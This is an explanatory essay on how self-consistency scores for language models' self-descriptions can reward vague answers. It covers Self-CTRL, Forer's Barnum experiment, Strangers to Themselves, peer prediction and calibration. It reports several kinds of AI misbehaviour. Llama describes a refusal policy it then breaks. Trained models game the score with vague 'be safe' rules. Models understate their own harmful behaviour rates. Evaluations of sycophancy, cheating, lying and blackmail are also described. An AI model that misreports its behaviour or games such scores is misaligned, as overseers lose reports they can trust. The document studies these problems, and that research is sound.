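# Vague self-descriptions and the scoring of self-consistency in language models

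## How can a vague self-description score well on self-consistency?

A language model answers questions about itself as readily as questions about anything else. A user can ask how often it gets arithmetic wrong, whether it would refuse a certain request, or why it gave the answer it just gave. The reply is a *self-description*: a statement by a model about its own behaviour, confidence or reasons. *Self-consistency* is agreement between a model's self-description and its behaviour. (The same word also names an unrelated technique, in which a program samples several answers to one question and takes the majority vote.)

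Researchers measure self-consistency, and some now train models to increase it. Both practices can reward vague self-descriptions, because a description that leaves nearly every outcome open is hard to contradict. Such a description can score high while giving the reader almost no information.

### Why developers want descriptions to match behaviour

A company that wants to know what its model will do can run thousands of tests or study the network's internal workings. Asking the model is far quicker, if the answer is reliable. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) add in *Self-CTRL* that users can get the answer through the channel they already use, and that a model which describes itself faithfully is easier to audit and trust. Their opening example is a model that did not describe itself faithfully. When asked how it handles requests that encourage discrimination, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small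 open model from Meta, replied that it would not respond to them. It then complied with a request to argue for ignoring non-Western thinkers.

Some developers are trying to make models describe themselves accurately. In the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to try to "accurately predict your own behaviors", and argues that people need to be able to trust what AI systems say about themselves. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a second output, separate from the main answer. Training rewards this output only for honesty, so a model gains by admitting that it cheated on a test. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain which features of an input had influenced their answers, using what models did when the input changed as the training signal.

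Without such training, models' self-descriptions match their behaviour poorly. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that self-reports barely correlate with human ratings of behaviour. On one scale, which measures something close to helpfulness, self-reports correlated fairly well with other language models' ratings (r = 0.53) but only weakly with human ratings of the same samples (r = 0.18).

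### What a self-consistency score computes

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) set out, in *Position*, the form that most checks of this kind share. A consistency function φ takes several inputs and the model's outputs, and returns a higher number the better the outputs agree. For self-descriptions, one input is a question about the model, and the output is its description *d*. The other inputs are ordinary questions, which are paired with the model's responses to form a set *D*. The score is the average of φ(*d*, *D*) over outputs drawn from the model.

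What φ looks like depends on the kind of description:

- **Traits.** The model answers a questionnaire item about, say, its honesty. φ then asks of a response to some other task whether the declared trait describes the behaviour in it.
- **Confidence.** The model states a probability that it will answer a question correctly, and then answers the question many times. φ compares the stated probability with the share of correct answers. Here someone outside the model has to mark the answers.
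- **Explanations.** The model reasons in writing before it answers. Researchers take the factor that the reasoning presents as decisive, change it in the question and ask again. φ returns 0 if the reasoning accounts for what happens to the answer and −1 if it does not.

A model can score well on self-consistency and still behave badly. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres and colleagues give the example "I refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word 'bomb'" and remark that this would be a poor policy. An accurate report of it would still be useful to anyone monitoring the model. A high score also does not show that the description reflects what went on inside the model. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that published tests of whether explanations are faithful compare only outputs. Separate internal processes could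 produce an answer and a matching explanation, so self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

In one test of self-consistency, researchers insert words into a question. If the model's answer changes and its explanation does not mention the inserted words, the explanation fails. But an explanation that repeats the entire question will mention any inserted word, so it cannot fail, even though it gives no clue to which word mattered.

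### Why a broader description never scores worse

The repeated question is an instance of a general fact about sets. Take any description and collect the behaviours it permits, meaning those a judge would accept as agreeing with it. Call this set *A*. The chance that the judge finds the model consistent is the chance that its actual behaviour falls in *A*. Now broaden the description, so that it permits everything in *A* and some further behaviours too, and call the larger set *B*. Then

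Pr(behaviour in *B*) = Pr(behaviour in *A*) + Pr(behaviour in *B* but not in *A*).

The last term cannot be negative, so broadening a description either raises its chance of passing or leaves it unchanged. A description that permits everything always passes. Likewise, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* states that the more specific any claim is, the less likely it is to be true. The argument applies only when the larger set contains the smaller one, so a broad description of the wrong behaviour can still be less likely to pass than a narrow description of the right one.

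Suppose that when a user objects to its answer, a model drops that answer on 10% of maths questions and 90% of ethics questions. Users ask the two kinds equally often, so the model drops its answer half the time overall. The table lists five things the model might say about itself, the outcomes each statement permits, and the share of cases in which a judge, checking one case at a time, would find the model's behaviour consistent with it.

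| Self-description | Permitted on maths | Permitted on ethics | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I never give way" | holds firm | holds firm | 50% |
| "I give way on ethics and not on maths" | holds firm | gives way | 90% |
| "I don't give way on maths; on ethics I may" | holds firm | either | 95% |
| "I sometimes give way" | either | either | 100% |
| "I give way on 10% of maths questions and 90% of ethics questions" | either | either | 100% |

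The second row scores 90% because half the cases are maths, where the model holds firm nine times in ten, and half are ethics, where it gives way nine times in ten (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.9). Making the claim about ethics vaguer raises the score to 95%, and making the claim about maths vaguer as well raises it to 100%. But the vaguer descriptions are less useful for predicting what the model will do. A reader who relies on the second description predicts correctly in 90% of cases, while one who knows only that the model sometimes gives way can do no better than 50%.

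The last row is perhaps the more damaging one. It is the most accurate and detailed of the five descriptions, but the judge cannot distinguish it from "sometimes" because no single case contradicts a percentage. A yes-or-no check on single cases lowers the score of the useful rule in the second row and does not reward the last row for giving exact frequencies.

Judging a whole batch at once still favours the vague self-description. Suppose a model answers ten maths and ten ethics questions, and the rule "ethics and not maths" has an independent 90% chance of correctly predicting whether it gives way on each one. The rule is right on all twenty with probability 0.9²⁰, about 12%. "I sometimes give way" is wrong only if the model always or never gives way, and the chance of that is below one in ten billion.

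### Hedging, generalising and refusing to commit

A model can avoid contradiction in several ways, and they respond to different treatment.

*Hedging* attaches so much uncertainty to a claim that hardly any outcome counts against it. The model in the example might say, "I would probably hold firm on maths, though I may well give way, and I could be wrong about this." This still makes a claim about maths, but the qualifications mean the model could hold firm or give way without contradicting it. The natural response is to ask for a number, because "85%" is more precise than "probably" with two caveats.

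*Generalising* replaces a precise claim with a broader one that is easier to satisfy. For example, "I sometimes give way" is true and expresses no doubt, but it leaves out the distinction between maths and ethics. Asking the model *when* it gives way helps recover that distinction, whereas asking how confident it is does not, because it can be entirely confident that it sometimes gives way.

*Refusing to commit* means making no claim that anyone could check. This includes abstaining, as in "As a language model, I have no way of knowing how I would react." Whether a refusal scores well depends on the scoring convention. One version of φ that Pres and colleagues offer in the position paper returns 0 for consistent outputs and −1 for inconsistent ones. Under the most literal reading, a refusal gets the top score because it contradicts nothing. If the scorer instead leaves refusals out of the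 average, a model can raise its score by declining wherever it is likely to be wrong.

Real answers mix the three, often in one sentence. Distinguishing them is still useful because fixing one may not fix the others.

### Honest uncertainty and true general statements

An answer can be unspecific without being evasive. Philosophers mostly use "vague" for terms with borderline cases. "Sometimes" is such a term, because it is unclear whether a model that gives way once in ten thousand conversations sometimes gives way, and the judge has to decide by taste. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also records a looser sense of the word, abnormal generality, which matters most for scoring. It treats generality as useful. Someone unsure which channel shows the weather can say "forty-something", which is less detailed than a single number but more likely to be right.

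Whether a general answer is adequate depends on whether the model's behavior has a pattern to report. Imagine a second model that gives way half the time on every kind of question, with no pattern anyone can find. "I give way about half the time and can't say when" is close to a complete account of that model. The same sentence is also true of the first model, whose overall rate is 50%, but it leaves out the gap between 10% and 90%. Both models get the same score for this answer, so the score alone can't show which one has left out a pattern.

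The first model's behaviour may show a clear gap between maths and ethics that the model cannot report. In that case its general answer is honest, but no more useful to the reader. Anthropic's constitution says that Claude's uncertainty should be calibrated, roughly meaning that its stated confidence should match how often its claims turn out right. It also counts deliberately vague or noncommittal answers as a breach of honesty when they are meant to avoid controversy or placate someone. Judging vagueness by its motive seems right for a speaker, but it is of little help in designing a scoring function whose only inputs are the description and the behaviour.

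A description is hard to contradict when it has a coarse *grain*. Grain is how finely a claim divides the possible outcomes, so "between 40 and 60%" has a finer grain than "sometimes". Covering more subjects does not give a description the same protection. "I never give way, on any subject" covers more than a rule about ethics and maths, but it is much easier to refute, and it scored 50% in the table.

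A precise self-description can still be a *generic description*, one that fits other models as well as the one giving it. For example, "I answer two plus two correctly more than 99% of the time" is precise and true, but generic. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' reports of how they would act agree with one another far better than with the reporting model's own behaviour.

### What happens when the score becomes a training target

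A lenient score used in training changes the model, rather than only misleading readers as it would in an evaluation. Self-CTRL uses reinforcement learning to increase the agreement between a model's self-descriptions and its behaviour. It samples several candidate descriptions, scores each against the model's behaviour, and shifts the model towards those that score higher than the rest of the group.

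In the running example, half the candidates read "I sometimes give way" and half read "I give way on ethics and not on maths". In nine cases out of ten, both versions agree with the behaviour, so all candidates score alike and the update favours neither version. In the tenth, only the vague sentence agrees with the behaviour, so the update favours it, and no case favours the specific rule.

In their position paper, Pres and colleagues concede that training can settle into what they call degenerate fixed points, which satisfy the consistency measure but are useless, such as a model so conservative that it trivially avoids contradiction. They conclude that models should not be trained for self-consistency in isolation, and they propose two alternatives. One is to train jointly for consistency and for ordinary objectives that reward helpfulness and specificity. The other is to apply consistency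 training afterwards, as a refinement, with a regularisation term that penalises the model more the further it drifts from its earlier version.

Both proposals are sensible, but neither is sufficient as it stands. Joint training works only if the reward for specificity outweighs the gain from vagueness, which in the example is 0.10 per case, the difference between 100% and 90%. The paper also does not settle how to identify specific descriptions so that they can be rewarded. Regularisation can keep a model from becoming vaguer, but it also makes it harder for a model that starts out vague to become more specific. Pres and colleagues report in *Self-CTRL* that Llama's descriptions were vague to begin with.

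In their experiments, they asked Llama to state rules for when it would refuse or comply with requests in areas such as privacy or hate speech. Under naive optimisation, the model often collapsed towards reporting that it followed the principle "be safe" in every situation. This may have been accurate, given the model's own idea of safety, but nobody could use it to predict when the model would refuse. Another trivial solution, in principle, was to refuse everything and say so.

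To counter vague self-descriptions, the researchers sorted requests into ten broad, separate categories so that one general principle would not cover them all. They prompted the model to give concrete criteria for what it would write, what it would not write, and under which conditions. Because "be safe" could mean refusing almost everything, a single judge would have interpreted it by its own assumptions, so they used a jury of eight. All eight judges ran on the same language model, but their instructions favoured or rejected different moral theories. When the researchers trained behaviour, they added a reward for engaging with requests that the stated rule did not forbid.

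These measures helped. When Google's Gemini wrote requests that Llama should refuse under its stated rules, Llama refused 92% of them after training on descriptions alone, up from 36%. But some of the trained rules show that concrete wording is not enough. One user asked for a company policy giving the AI assistant ultimate control over which projects come first. Before training, Llama's stated rule for such topics concerned statements about its own inner workings, and the jury scored its compliance 0.00 for consistency with that rule. After training, its rule for requests about "human control over AI" was that it would not explain how to hack credit card systems or describe methods of suicide. Llama still wrote the policy, and the score was now 1.00. All eight jurors accepted the rule, although they had instructions to reject any rule on a different topic from the request. The rule is far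 more definite than "be safe", but it permits nearly any response to this request, and the set argument depends only on what a description permits.

A second model, Qwen3-8B, had a related problem. It complied with almost every request in the training data, so the data hardly ever tested where its refusals began. The extra behaviours that a vague rule allowed almost never occurred, so vague and specific rules could earn similar scores. Pres and colleagues recommend more data near the boundary, with requests that the model refuses as well as requests it complies with. A wrong specific rule could then fail, though a vague rule would still pass.

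### Why the protection for confidence does not reach free text

The framework works better for stated confidence. In the position paper, φ compares the model's stated probability with its actual accuracy using a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score when a forecaster reports its true belief. A model that expects to be right 90% of the time but says 50% to be safe therefore has a worse expected score than if it had said 90%.

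The first Self-CTRL experiment uses a similar score. Llama learned to simulate the flips of 100 named coins, each with its own bias, and then had to state each coin's bias as a number. The score was the likelihood of the model's own flips given that number. On the coins used for consistency training, the R² between stated and simulated bias rose from −0.23 to 0.65. A perfect match has an R² of 1, while giving the same answer for every coin yields at most 0, which is the result of naming the average bias.

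That protection applies only to confidence stated as a number. "I'm usually reliable on questions like this" also expresses confidence, but no scoring rule applies to it until someone turns it into a probability. For traits, φ measures only whether the declared trait describes the behaviour. "I am helpful / harmless / honest" appears in the position paper as an example of a description that φ might score, and a great many responses would satisfy it.

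Pres and colleagues tried to extend the idea to free text in *Self-CTRL*. Ideally, each juror would read the stated rule and assign probabilities to the model's possible responses, much as a stated coin bias assigns probabilities to heads and tails. A rule that fitted every response would then spread its probability thinly and score badly. In practice, the jurors' probabilities varied too little to train on, and it was hard to ensure that jurors applied the rule instead of their own view of a good response. The researchers instead asked only whether a response satisfied the rule, yes or no. A vague rule such as "I sometimes give way" passes that kind of check every time. They regard this as the biggest limitation of the work and suggest that larger judge models might do better.

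## Do models' self-descriptions say anything specific to the model?

A model's self-description can match its behaviour because it would match almost any model's behaviour. Psychologists had the same problem with descriptions of people, and a classroom experiment from the 1940s shows it in its simplest form.

### One personality sketch for a whole class

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) gave 39 psychology students a questionnaire about their hobbies, reading and secret hopes. A week later, each student received a typed personality sketch with their own name on it. The sketches were identical, and Forer had taken most of the thirteen statements from a newsstand astrology book. Not knowing this, the students rated from 0 to 5 how well the sketch revealed their basic personality characteristics. Sixteen gave it 5, eighteen gave it 4, four gave it 3 and one gave it 2, for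 an average of 4.26.

The students also marked each statement true, false or uncertain, and on average they accepted 10.2 of the thirteen. All but one agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves, and they were probably right. Dickson and Kelly (1985) point out in their review of later experiments, *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, that people accept many such statements because the statements fit and because people have nothing to compare them with. But a statement that fits 38 people in a class of 39 rules out only one of them. Forer compared such statements to having two eyes, which is true of every vertebrate and so doesn't help tell one from another.

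The students' ratings therefore showed that the sketch fitted them well, but not how much it revealed about any particular student. People can judge fit and specificity separately when asked. In one experiment that Dickson and Kelly describe, participants rated a generic profile as more accurate than feedback from a real personality test, but less specific to them.

The review also says that clients may praise clinicians more for vague, general interpretations than for accurate, specific ones, and so teach them to give more vague ones. This incentive resembles training a model on a lenient score.

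### Asking twelve models about nine behaviours

Forer's students would have seen that their sketches were identical if they had compared them. *Strangers to Themselves*, by Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar, makes that comparison for language models. In nine behavioural evaluations, they measured how often each model showed a behaviour under various conditions and asked the models to predict those rates. The sycophancy evaluation tested whether models tell users what they want to hear, with exam subjects as the conditions. After a model answered a multiple-choice question, a user insisted that a different option was correct, and the rate was the share of correct answers that the model then abandoned. Other evaluations covered demographic bias, cheating for points, lying under pressure, and blackmail and similar acts by AI agents.

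The twelve entries comprised six small or mid-sized models and three frontier models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each of the three with reasoning switched on and off. Blandfort and Pawar scored predictions by their correlation *r* with the measured rates across conditions. Perfect predictions score 1. A model that gives the same number for every condition scores 0, because it has said nothing about where the behaviour is more common. This takes away the advantage of "I sometimes give way", which becomes a constant as soon as anyone turns it into a number. (Correlation has a blind spot of its own, since predictions that are 20 points too low everywhere still score 1. The study reports the size of the errors separately.)

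| What the predictor saw | Whose behaviour the question concerned | Mean *r* |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model's own | +0.04 |
| A description of the situation | AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model's own | +0.19 |
| The same rates, shown to a separate analyst model | The measured model's | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | The model's own | +0.24 |
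| The exact test items | "Capable AI agents in general" | +0.28 |
| The exact test items, shown to the other models | Each answering model's own, then averaged | +0.35 |

Direct self-report was almost useless, at +0.04. Seeing the exact items raised the figure to +0.24, but asking the same question about AI agents in general did just as well. The difference between the two was −0.03 (95% CI −0.10 to +0.03). A model's record of its own past behaviour was also more useful to an outside analyst than to the model itself.

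The +0.35 is the most striking number in the table, but averaging explains some of it. A mean of several models' answers is less noisy than one model's answer, so it might score higher even if each model knew a little about itself. A fairer comparison is between how well one model's answers match its own behaviour and how well they match every other model's. The answers correlated at +0.27 with the answering model's behaviour and at +0.25 with other models' behaviour, a self-advantage of +0.02.

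The models may have hardly differed, leaving nothing specific to know. Blandfort and Pawar checked this by estimating the share of the reliable variation in a model's rates that the other models' behaviour doesn't explain. They correlated each model's rates with the average rates of the rest, divided the result by the highest correlation that measurement noise allows, and subtracted the square of that ratio from one. For instance, a correlation of 0.6 and a ceiling of 0.9 give a model-specific share of 1 − (0.6/0.9)² = 0.56. The share was only about 0.04 on factual knowledge, because models find the same subjects hard, so a null result there means little. It was about 0.97 on an evaluation in which the model plays an airline's customer-service agent and a user pushes it to break company policy. Models' predictions of their own rates on that evaluation scored only +0.11, even when they were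 shown the items. But they saw only the opening of each conversation, so some of this failure may come from the difficulty of forecasting a long exchange.

A small part of models' success at predicting their own behaviour may come from self-knowledge. After accounting for how other models behave, Blandfort and Pawar still found a correlation of +0.12 between models' predictions from the exact items and their actual behaviour. They are cautious about this figure because it also reflects any skill at reading the items that the rest of the pool lacks.

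The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was to make the answers more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harm, models put their own rate 15 percentage points lower than that of AI agents in general when they saw only a description, and 9 points lower when they saw the items. On factual knowledge, where a high rate is good, they put their own rate higher. The flattering answers were sometimes more accurate. On cheating for points, models' answers about AI agents in general overstated the true rate by 31 points on average, while their answers about themselves came within 2 points of it.

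Blandfort and Pawar fixed their main claims in writing before they scored the test data, and nine of the thirteen outcomes they had specified held exactly. They list several limits:

- The frontier models' self-reports were no better than the smaller models', but the interval is too wide to exclude a modest improvement.
- Some of the safest models never misbehaved on certain evaluations, which left no variation to predict. The models may also have noticed that they were under test.
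- A single number can lose conditions that a fuller answer would have stated.
- The study cannot fully separate a model that does not know from one that misreports.

The last two matter for free text. A model that predicts rates badly might still describe itself informatively, and nobody has run these controls on open-ended descriptions at a similar scale.

### Precise answers can be generic too

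On the evaluation of misuse under escalating pressure, every model, given a description of the situation, put its own rate at 0% in every condition. The measured rates averaged about 42%. The models' answer is generic because it doesn't distinguish any of them from the others, but it is not vague, because it is an exact figure that their behaviour plainly contradicted.

The transcripts suggest why. A model tends to state a policy ("I would not") and answer zero when asked "would you", but it estimates a frequency when asked about a typical AI assistant. When Blandfort and Pawar changed only the subject of the question, the share of answers that were exactly 0 fell from 72% to 49%.

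A self-description can also be vague but specific to the model. "I give way more easily than most models" is imprecise, yet it describes this model in a way that is false of most others. "I sometimes make mistakes" is both vague and generic. The two faults need different treatment. Asking for a number makes an answer more precise, but the answer can still be generic, as the 0% answers were. Finding out whether an answer is generic requires checking it against other models.

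### Evidence that models know something about themselves

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) reports what looks like the opposite result. The researchers finetuned a model, or trained it further on a narrow task, to predict properties of its own response to a prompt, such as a particular character in it. They then trained a second model on the first one's recorded behaviour and had it make the same predictions. The second model should have done as well if the records contained everything there was to know, but it did worse. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. Binder and colleagues took this as a sign of introspection, by which they mean knowledge that comes from a model's internal states and not from its training data.

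The advantage did not hold on questions about sycophancy, where the two predictors scored about the same (74.5% and 76.5%), and the method failed when the response to predict was long.

Critics have mostly disputed the explanation. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models with different training data or learning biases may differ in how well they predict a given behaviour, even if neither introspects. The paper also tested models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical, a test summarised in a later survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). A model's judgements tracked the probabilities it assigned to the sentences no better than they tracked other models' probabilities.

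A simpler objection is that a finetuned model might treat "What is the third letter of your response?" as "What is the third letter of the answer?" and just answer that. This objection appears in the online discussion of the work, under the post *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*. The reply there is that doing this reliably, on questions where the model's answer differs from other models' answers, would still count as minimal introspection.

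In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that Binder's models had access to something an outsider lacked. They note, as Binder's team had, that the model could be simulating its own response and identifying the property from the result. For Singh and colleagues, introspection in the strong sense requires more than that. The model must represent its own states as states, just as some computer programs can inspect their own variables as well as use them.

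That distinction matters for theories of mind, but less for predicting what a model will do. A simulation is useful if it predicts the model better than any outsider can, whatever one calls it. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) offers a criterion that fits this purpose better. It requires a model to report on itself more accurately than another model with the same external information.

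The evidence is mixed by that criterion. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested models without finetuning them, on tasks such as predicting the *k*-th word of their own reply or their eventual choice in an ethical dilemma. Models predicted themselves better on average than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) likewise finds that a model's explanations of its own behaviour help predict that behaviour more than other models' explanations do. Guo and colleagues trained models on explanations of similar models' predictions. The trained models' explanations often matched their own current behaviour better than the behaviour they had been trained to explain, but only while the two behaviours stayed sufficiently similar.

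In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) added the internal pattern for a concept, such as text in capitals, to a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) and asked whether it noticed anything. The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Singh and colleagues doubt that this shows awareness of the intervention itself. In their version of the experiment, open models often reported that a concept had been added when only the wording of the prompt had pushed them towards it.

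Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, came closest to repeating Binder's comparison on everyday behaviour. They took real user prompts, found odd responses and edited the prompts to see what had caused them. One model misdescribed the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed its parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then trained models to predict whether such an edit would change their behaviour. Training helped, but models trained on another model's results did as well as those trained on their own results, so the comparison gave no evidence of privileged access.

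Much of the disagreement goes away if predicting one response and knowing one's habits are separate abilities. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar tested this directly by training Llama-3.3-70B using Binder's method. Its accuracy at predicting single responses rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its score for self-reports about rates of behaviour hardly moved, from +0.18 to +0.19. Three other models showed much the same split. Blandfort and Pawar offer the interpretation that the computation producing a response already contains that response's properties, so training only has to connect them to an answer. They suggest that no single computation contains the rate at which a model gives way across hundreds of situations. Users who ask a model to describe itself are mostly asking about such rates.

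### What training does to the descriptions

Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models directly to predict how much more often they endorsed a behaviour when endorsing it meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". The size of this difference varies considerably between models. On categories left out of training, the correlation between predicted and actual differences rose from 0.46 to 0.93 for Llama and from −0.17 to 0.72 for DeepSeek. Gemma and Qwen each had a correlation of 0.76 before training. This seems to conflict with a general finding of no self-knowledge, but their predictions would have to be compared with other models' answers before the result could count against such a finding.

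The gains did not spread broadly to other behaviours or kinds of question. Training also changed the behaviour that the models were describing. On the demographic-bias evaluation, Gemma's self-reports improved by 0.41, but the average behaviour of the other models also became a better predictor of Gemma's behaviour, by 0.12. Some of Gemma's apparent gain in self-knowledge therefore came from its behaviour becoming more typical, which would have made a generic description more accurate too.

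No published experiment appears to have measured how specific a model's self-descriptions are before and after training for self-consistency, with a comparison group trained on some other reward. The closest evidence that such training makes descriptions vaguer is Llama's collapse towards "be safe" in *Self-CTRL*. The argument that a lenient score favours vagueness is sound, but nobody has established how large the effect is in practice.

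### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Economists and computer scientists faced a version of this problem when they tried to pay people for opinions that nobody could check, such as whether a photograph is offensive. One idea is to pay two raters when they agree, but raters who both answer "yes" to everything collect the full payment without looking at the photographs. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) paid online participants under a scheme from this family, known as peer prediction, and found that they coordinated on uninformative answers. Without the scheme, most participants told the truth.

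Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed subtracting the agreement that would arise anyway. In its simplest form, their mechanism uses one task that both raters have done and two further tasks, one from each rater:

payment = (1 if they agree on the shared task, else 0) − (1 if rater A's answer on the second task equals rater B's answer on the third, else 0).

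Raters who always answer "yes" agree on the shared task and also across the two unrelated tasks, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. If half the photographs are offensive and each rater independently judges 80% of them correctly, two honest raters are both right or both wrong about a shared photograph with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. They agree across unrelated photographs half the time, so they earn 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18 on average. For yes-or-no tasks and raters who do better than guessing, Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that honest effort is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more.

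The same subtraction works for self-descriptions if the model's behaviour replaces the second rater. The scorer compares what the description implies about one case with what the model did in that case, and then with what it did in another case picked at random. One example is the earlier model that gives way on 10% of maths questions and 90% of ethics questions, with the two kinds equally common.

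| Self-description | Agreement on the right case | Agreement on a random case | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I never give way" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| "I give way on ethics and not on maths" | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| "I don't give way on maths; on ethics I may" | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| "I sometimes give way" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

In the third row, the claim about ethics always passes and the claim about maths passes half the time against a random case, so the average is 0.75. Making half of the rule vague now halves the score, whereas before it raised the score from 90% to 95%. Like the last row, "I sometimes make mistakes" scores zero because right and wrong answers to any question both fit it. Vagueness still raises the score where the specific claim would be wrong. A model that wrongly claimed to hold firm on ethics would score lower than with "I may". That seems right, since a model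 that can't identify a pattern shouldn't lose points for reporting that.

Later mechanisms handle more than two possible answers. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, count two answers as agreeing if they occur together more often than they would by chance. Kong and Schoenebeck (2019), in *An Information Theoretic Framework for Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, reward mutual information, a measure of how much one set of answers reveals about another. Blurring an answer can never increase mutual information. This is nearly the opposite of plain agreement, under which broadening a description could never lower its score, as the previous section showed.

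These refinements create a new problem when used to score self-descriptions, because they match answers to behaviour statistically, regardless of what the words mean. "I may give way" on ethics and "I hold firm" on maths are different phrases that line up perfectly with the two topics, so the third description in the table would earn the full 0.40. So would a model that said the opposite of the truth, that it gives way on maths and holds firm on ethics. A statistician could decode those answers, but they would mislead an ordinary reader. This case is realistic, because Blandfort and Pawar found that some models rate themselves as resistant to pressure in the very subjects where they give in. For descriptions that people will read, the cruder mechanism is safer, because it takes the words at face value and gives the inverted description −0.40.

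### Where the correction goes wrong

The case-by-case subtraction removes credit for descriptions that fit every situation, but not for descriptions that fit every model. If all models give way on ethics and hold firm on maths, the rule still earns 0.40 even though it is generic. To remove that credit, the scorer has to measure how well the description agrees with other models' behaviour in the same cases, and subtract that agreement instead. The self-advantage of +0.02 is calculated this way, but with correlation in place of agreement.

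Either subtraction can leave a true and useful statement with little or no credit. Models mostly struggle with the same exam subjects, so a model that described its weak subjects perfectly would get almost no credit in a comparison with other models, even though a user deciding whether to trust its chemistry would want to know. Comparing cases has the same effect when behaviour never varies. In the tests of blackmail and similar acts, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never misbehaved. "I never do that" would have been a true and reassuring statement for them, but it could not have received any credit because it fitted every case equally well.

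Descriptions of rare behaviour score almost as badly, even when they are accurate. If a model does something in a share *p* of cases, and its description identifies every one of them correctly, agreement on the right case is 1 and agreement on a random case is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². The difference is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.50 for something the model does half the time and about 0.02 for something it does once in a hundred cases. A model that could say exactly when it would leak a secret might therefore score lower for that than for describing how it uses commas. Scorers can divide the difference by the maximum available, but for rare behaviour both numbers would be small and noisy.

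The subtraction also fails to reward exact frequencies. "I give way on 10% of maths questions and 90% of ethics questions" is compatible with either outcome in any single case, so it scores zero, like "sometimes". If the scorer instead turns each percentage into a random yes-or-no prediction with that probability, agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and the score is 0.32. The simpler description "I give way on ethics questions but not on maths questions" scores 0.40, so a model would score higher by rounding its probabilities to 0 and 100%.

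How specific a self-description appears depends on which other models it is compared with. Suppose a model says "I give way on ethics and not on maths", and this agrees with its behaviour in 90% of cases. Against a pool of models that give way half the time on everything, the description scores 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. The same description scores 0 against near-copies of the model and 0.80 against models with the opposite habit. Blandfort and Pawar left other versions of the same underlying model out of their comparisons, and they note that their estimates of what is model-specific depend on the pool. A developer who picked the pool after seeing the results could make the same description look distinctive or empty, so the pool has to be chosen before the results are known.

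## Why can a forecast be perfectly calibrated and still say nothing?

The most accurate description in the running example, "I give way on 10% of maths questions and 90% of ethics questions", earned no credit for its percentages when a judge looked at one case at a time. The percentages can be tested over a long run of cases, usually for *calibration*, which means that events given probability *p* happen in a share *p* of cases. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* gives the example of a forecaster who assigns 30% to many events, 30% of which then happen.

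Suppose that before each question a model forecasts the chance that it will drop its answer if the user objects. It then drops 10 of its 100 answers to maths questions and 90 of its 100 answers to ethics questions. A forecast of 50% every time would be perfectly calibrated, because the model dropped 100 of its 200 answers. Forecasts of 10% for maths and 90% for ethics would be too, but only these would show a reader that the model is more likely to drop its answers on ethics.

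Höltgen (2026) points out in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that calibration lets you predict how many events will occur but not which ones. That is enough for a company that only needs to know how many reversals to expect in 10,000 similar conversations. The constant 50% forecast and the separate forecasts for maths and ethics both give 5,000. But the constant forecast is calibrated only for an even mix of subjects. If four questions in five are about maths, the model reverses its answer 26% of the time, so 50% is much too high. The separate forecasts stay calibrated whatever the mix.

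### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration for language models is *expected calibration error*. Researchers sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and for each bin find the gap between the average forecast and the share of events that happened. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more forecasts. Both forecasts above have an error of zero.

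Suppose a model predicts 30% for maths and 70% for ethics. It is 20 points off on each subject, so its error is 0.20. By this measure it is worse than a model that always predicts 50%, even though its predictions show which subject to worry about. Training a model only to reduce this error could therefore make its useful predictions useless.

Wide bins can hide worse faults. Suppose a model gives way on 10% of maths questions and 90% of ethics questions, but predicts 55% for maths and 45% for ethics, which is the wrong way round. With five equal bins, both forecasts fall in the 40–60% bin. The average forecast there is 50% and the model gives way half the time, so the calibration error is zero. Ten bins would separate the two forecasts and give an error of 0.45.

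### The Brier score

Weather forecasters had to deal with this problem long before language models existed. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that scoring systems tempted forecasters to hedge, or to forecast something other than what they expected. He proposed a score that has since taken his name. For a yes-or-no event, it is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. (Brier added up the squared differences for both outcomes, so his own figures are twice as large as those used here.)

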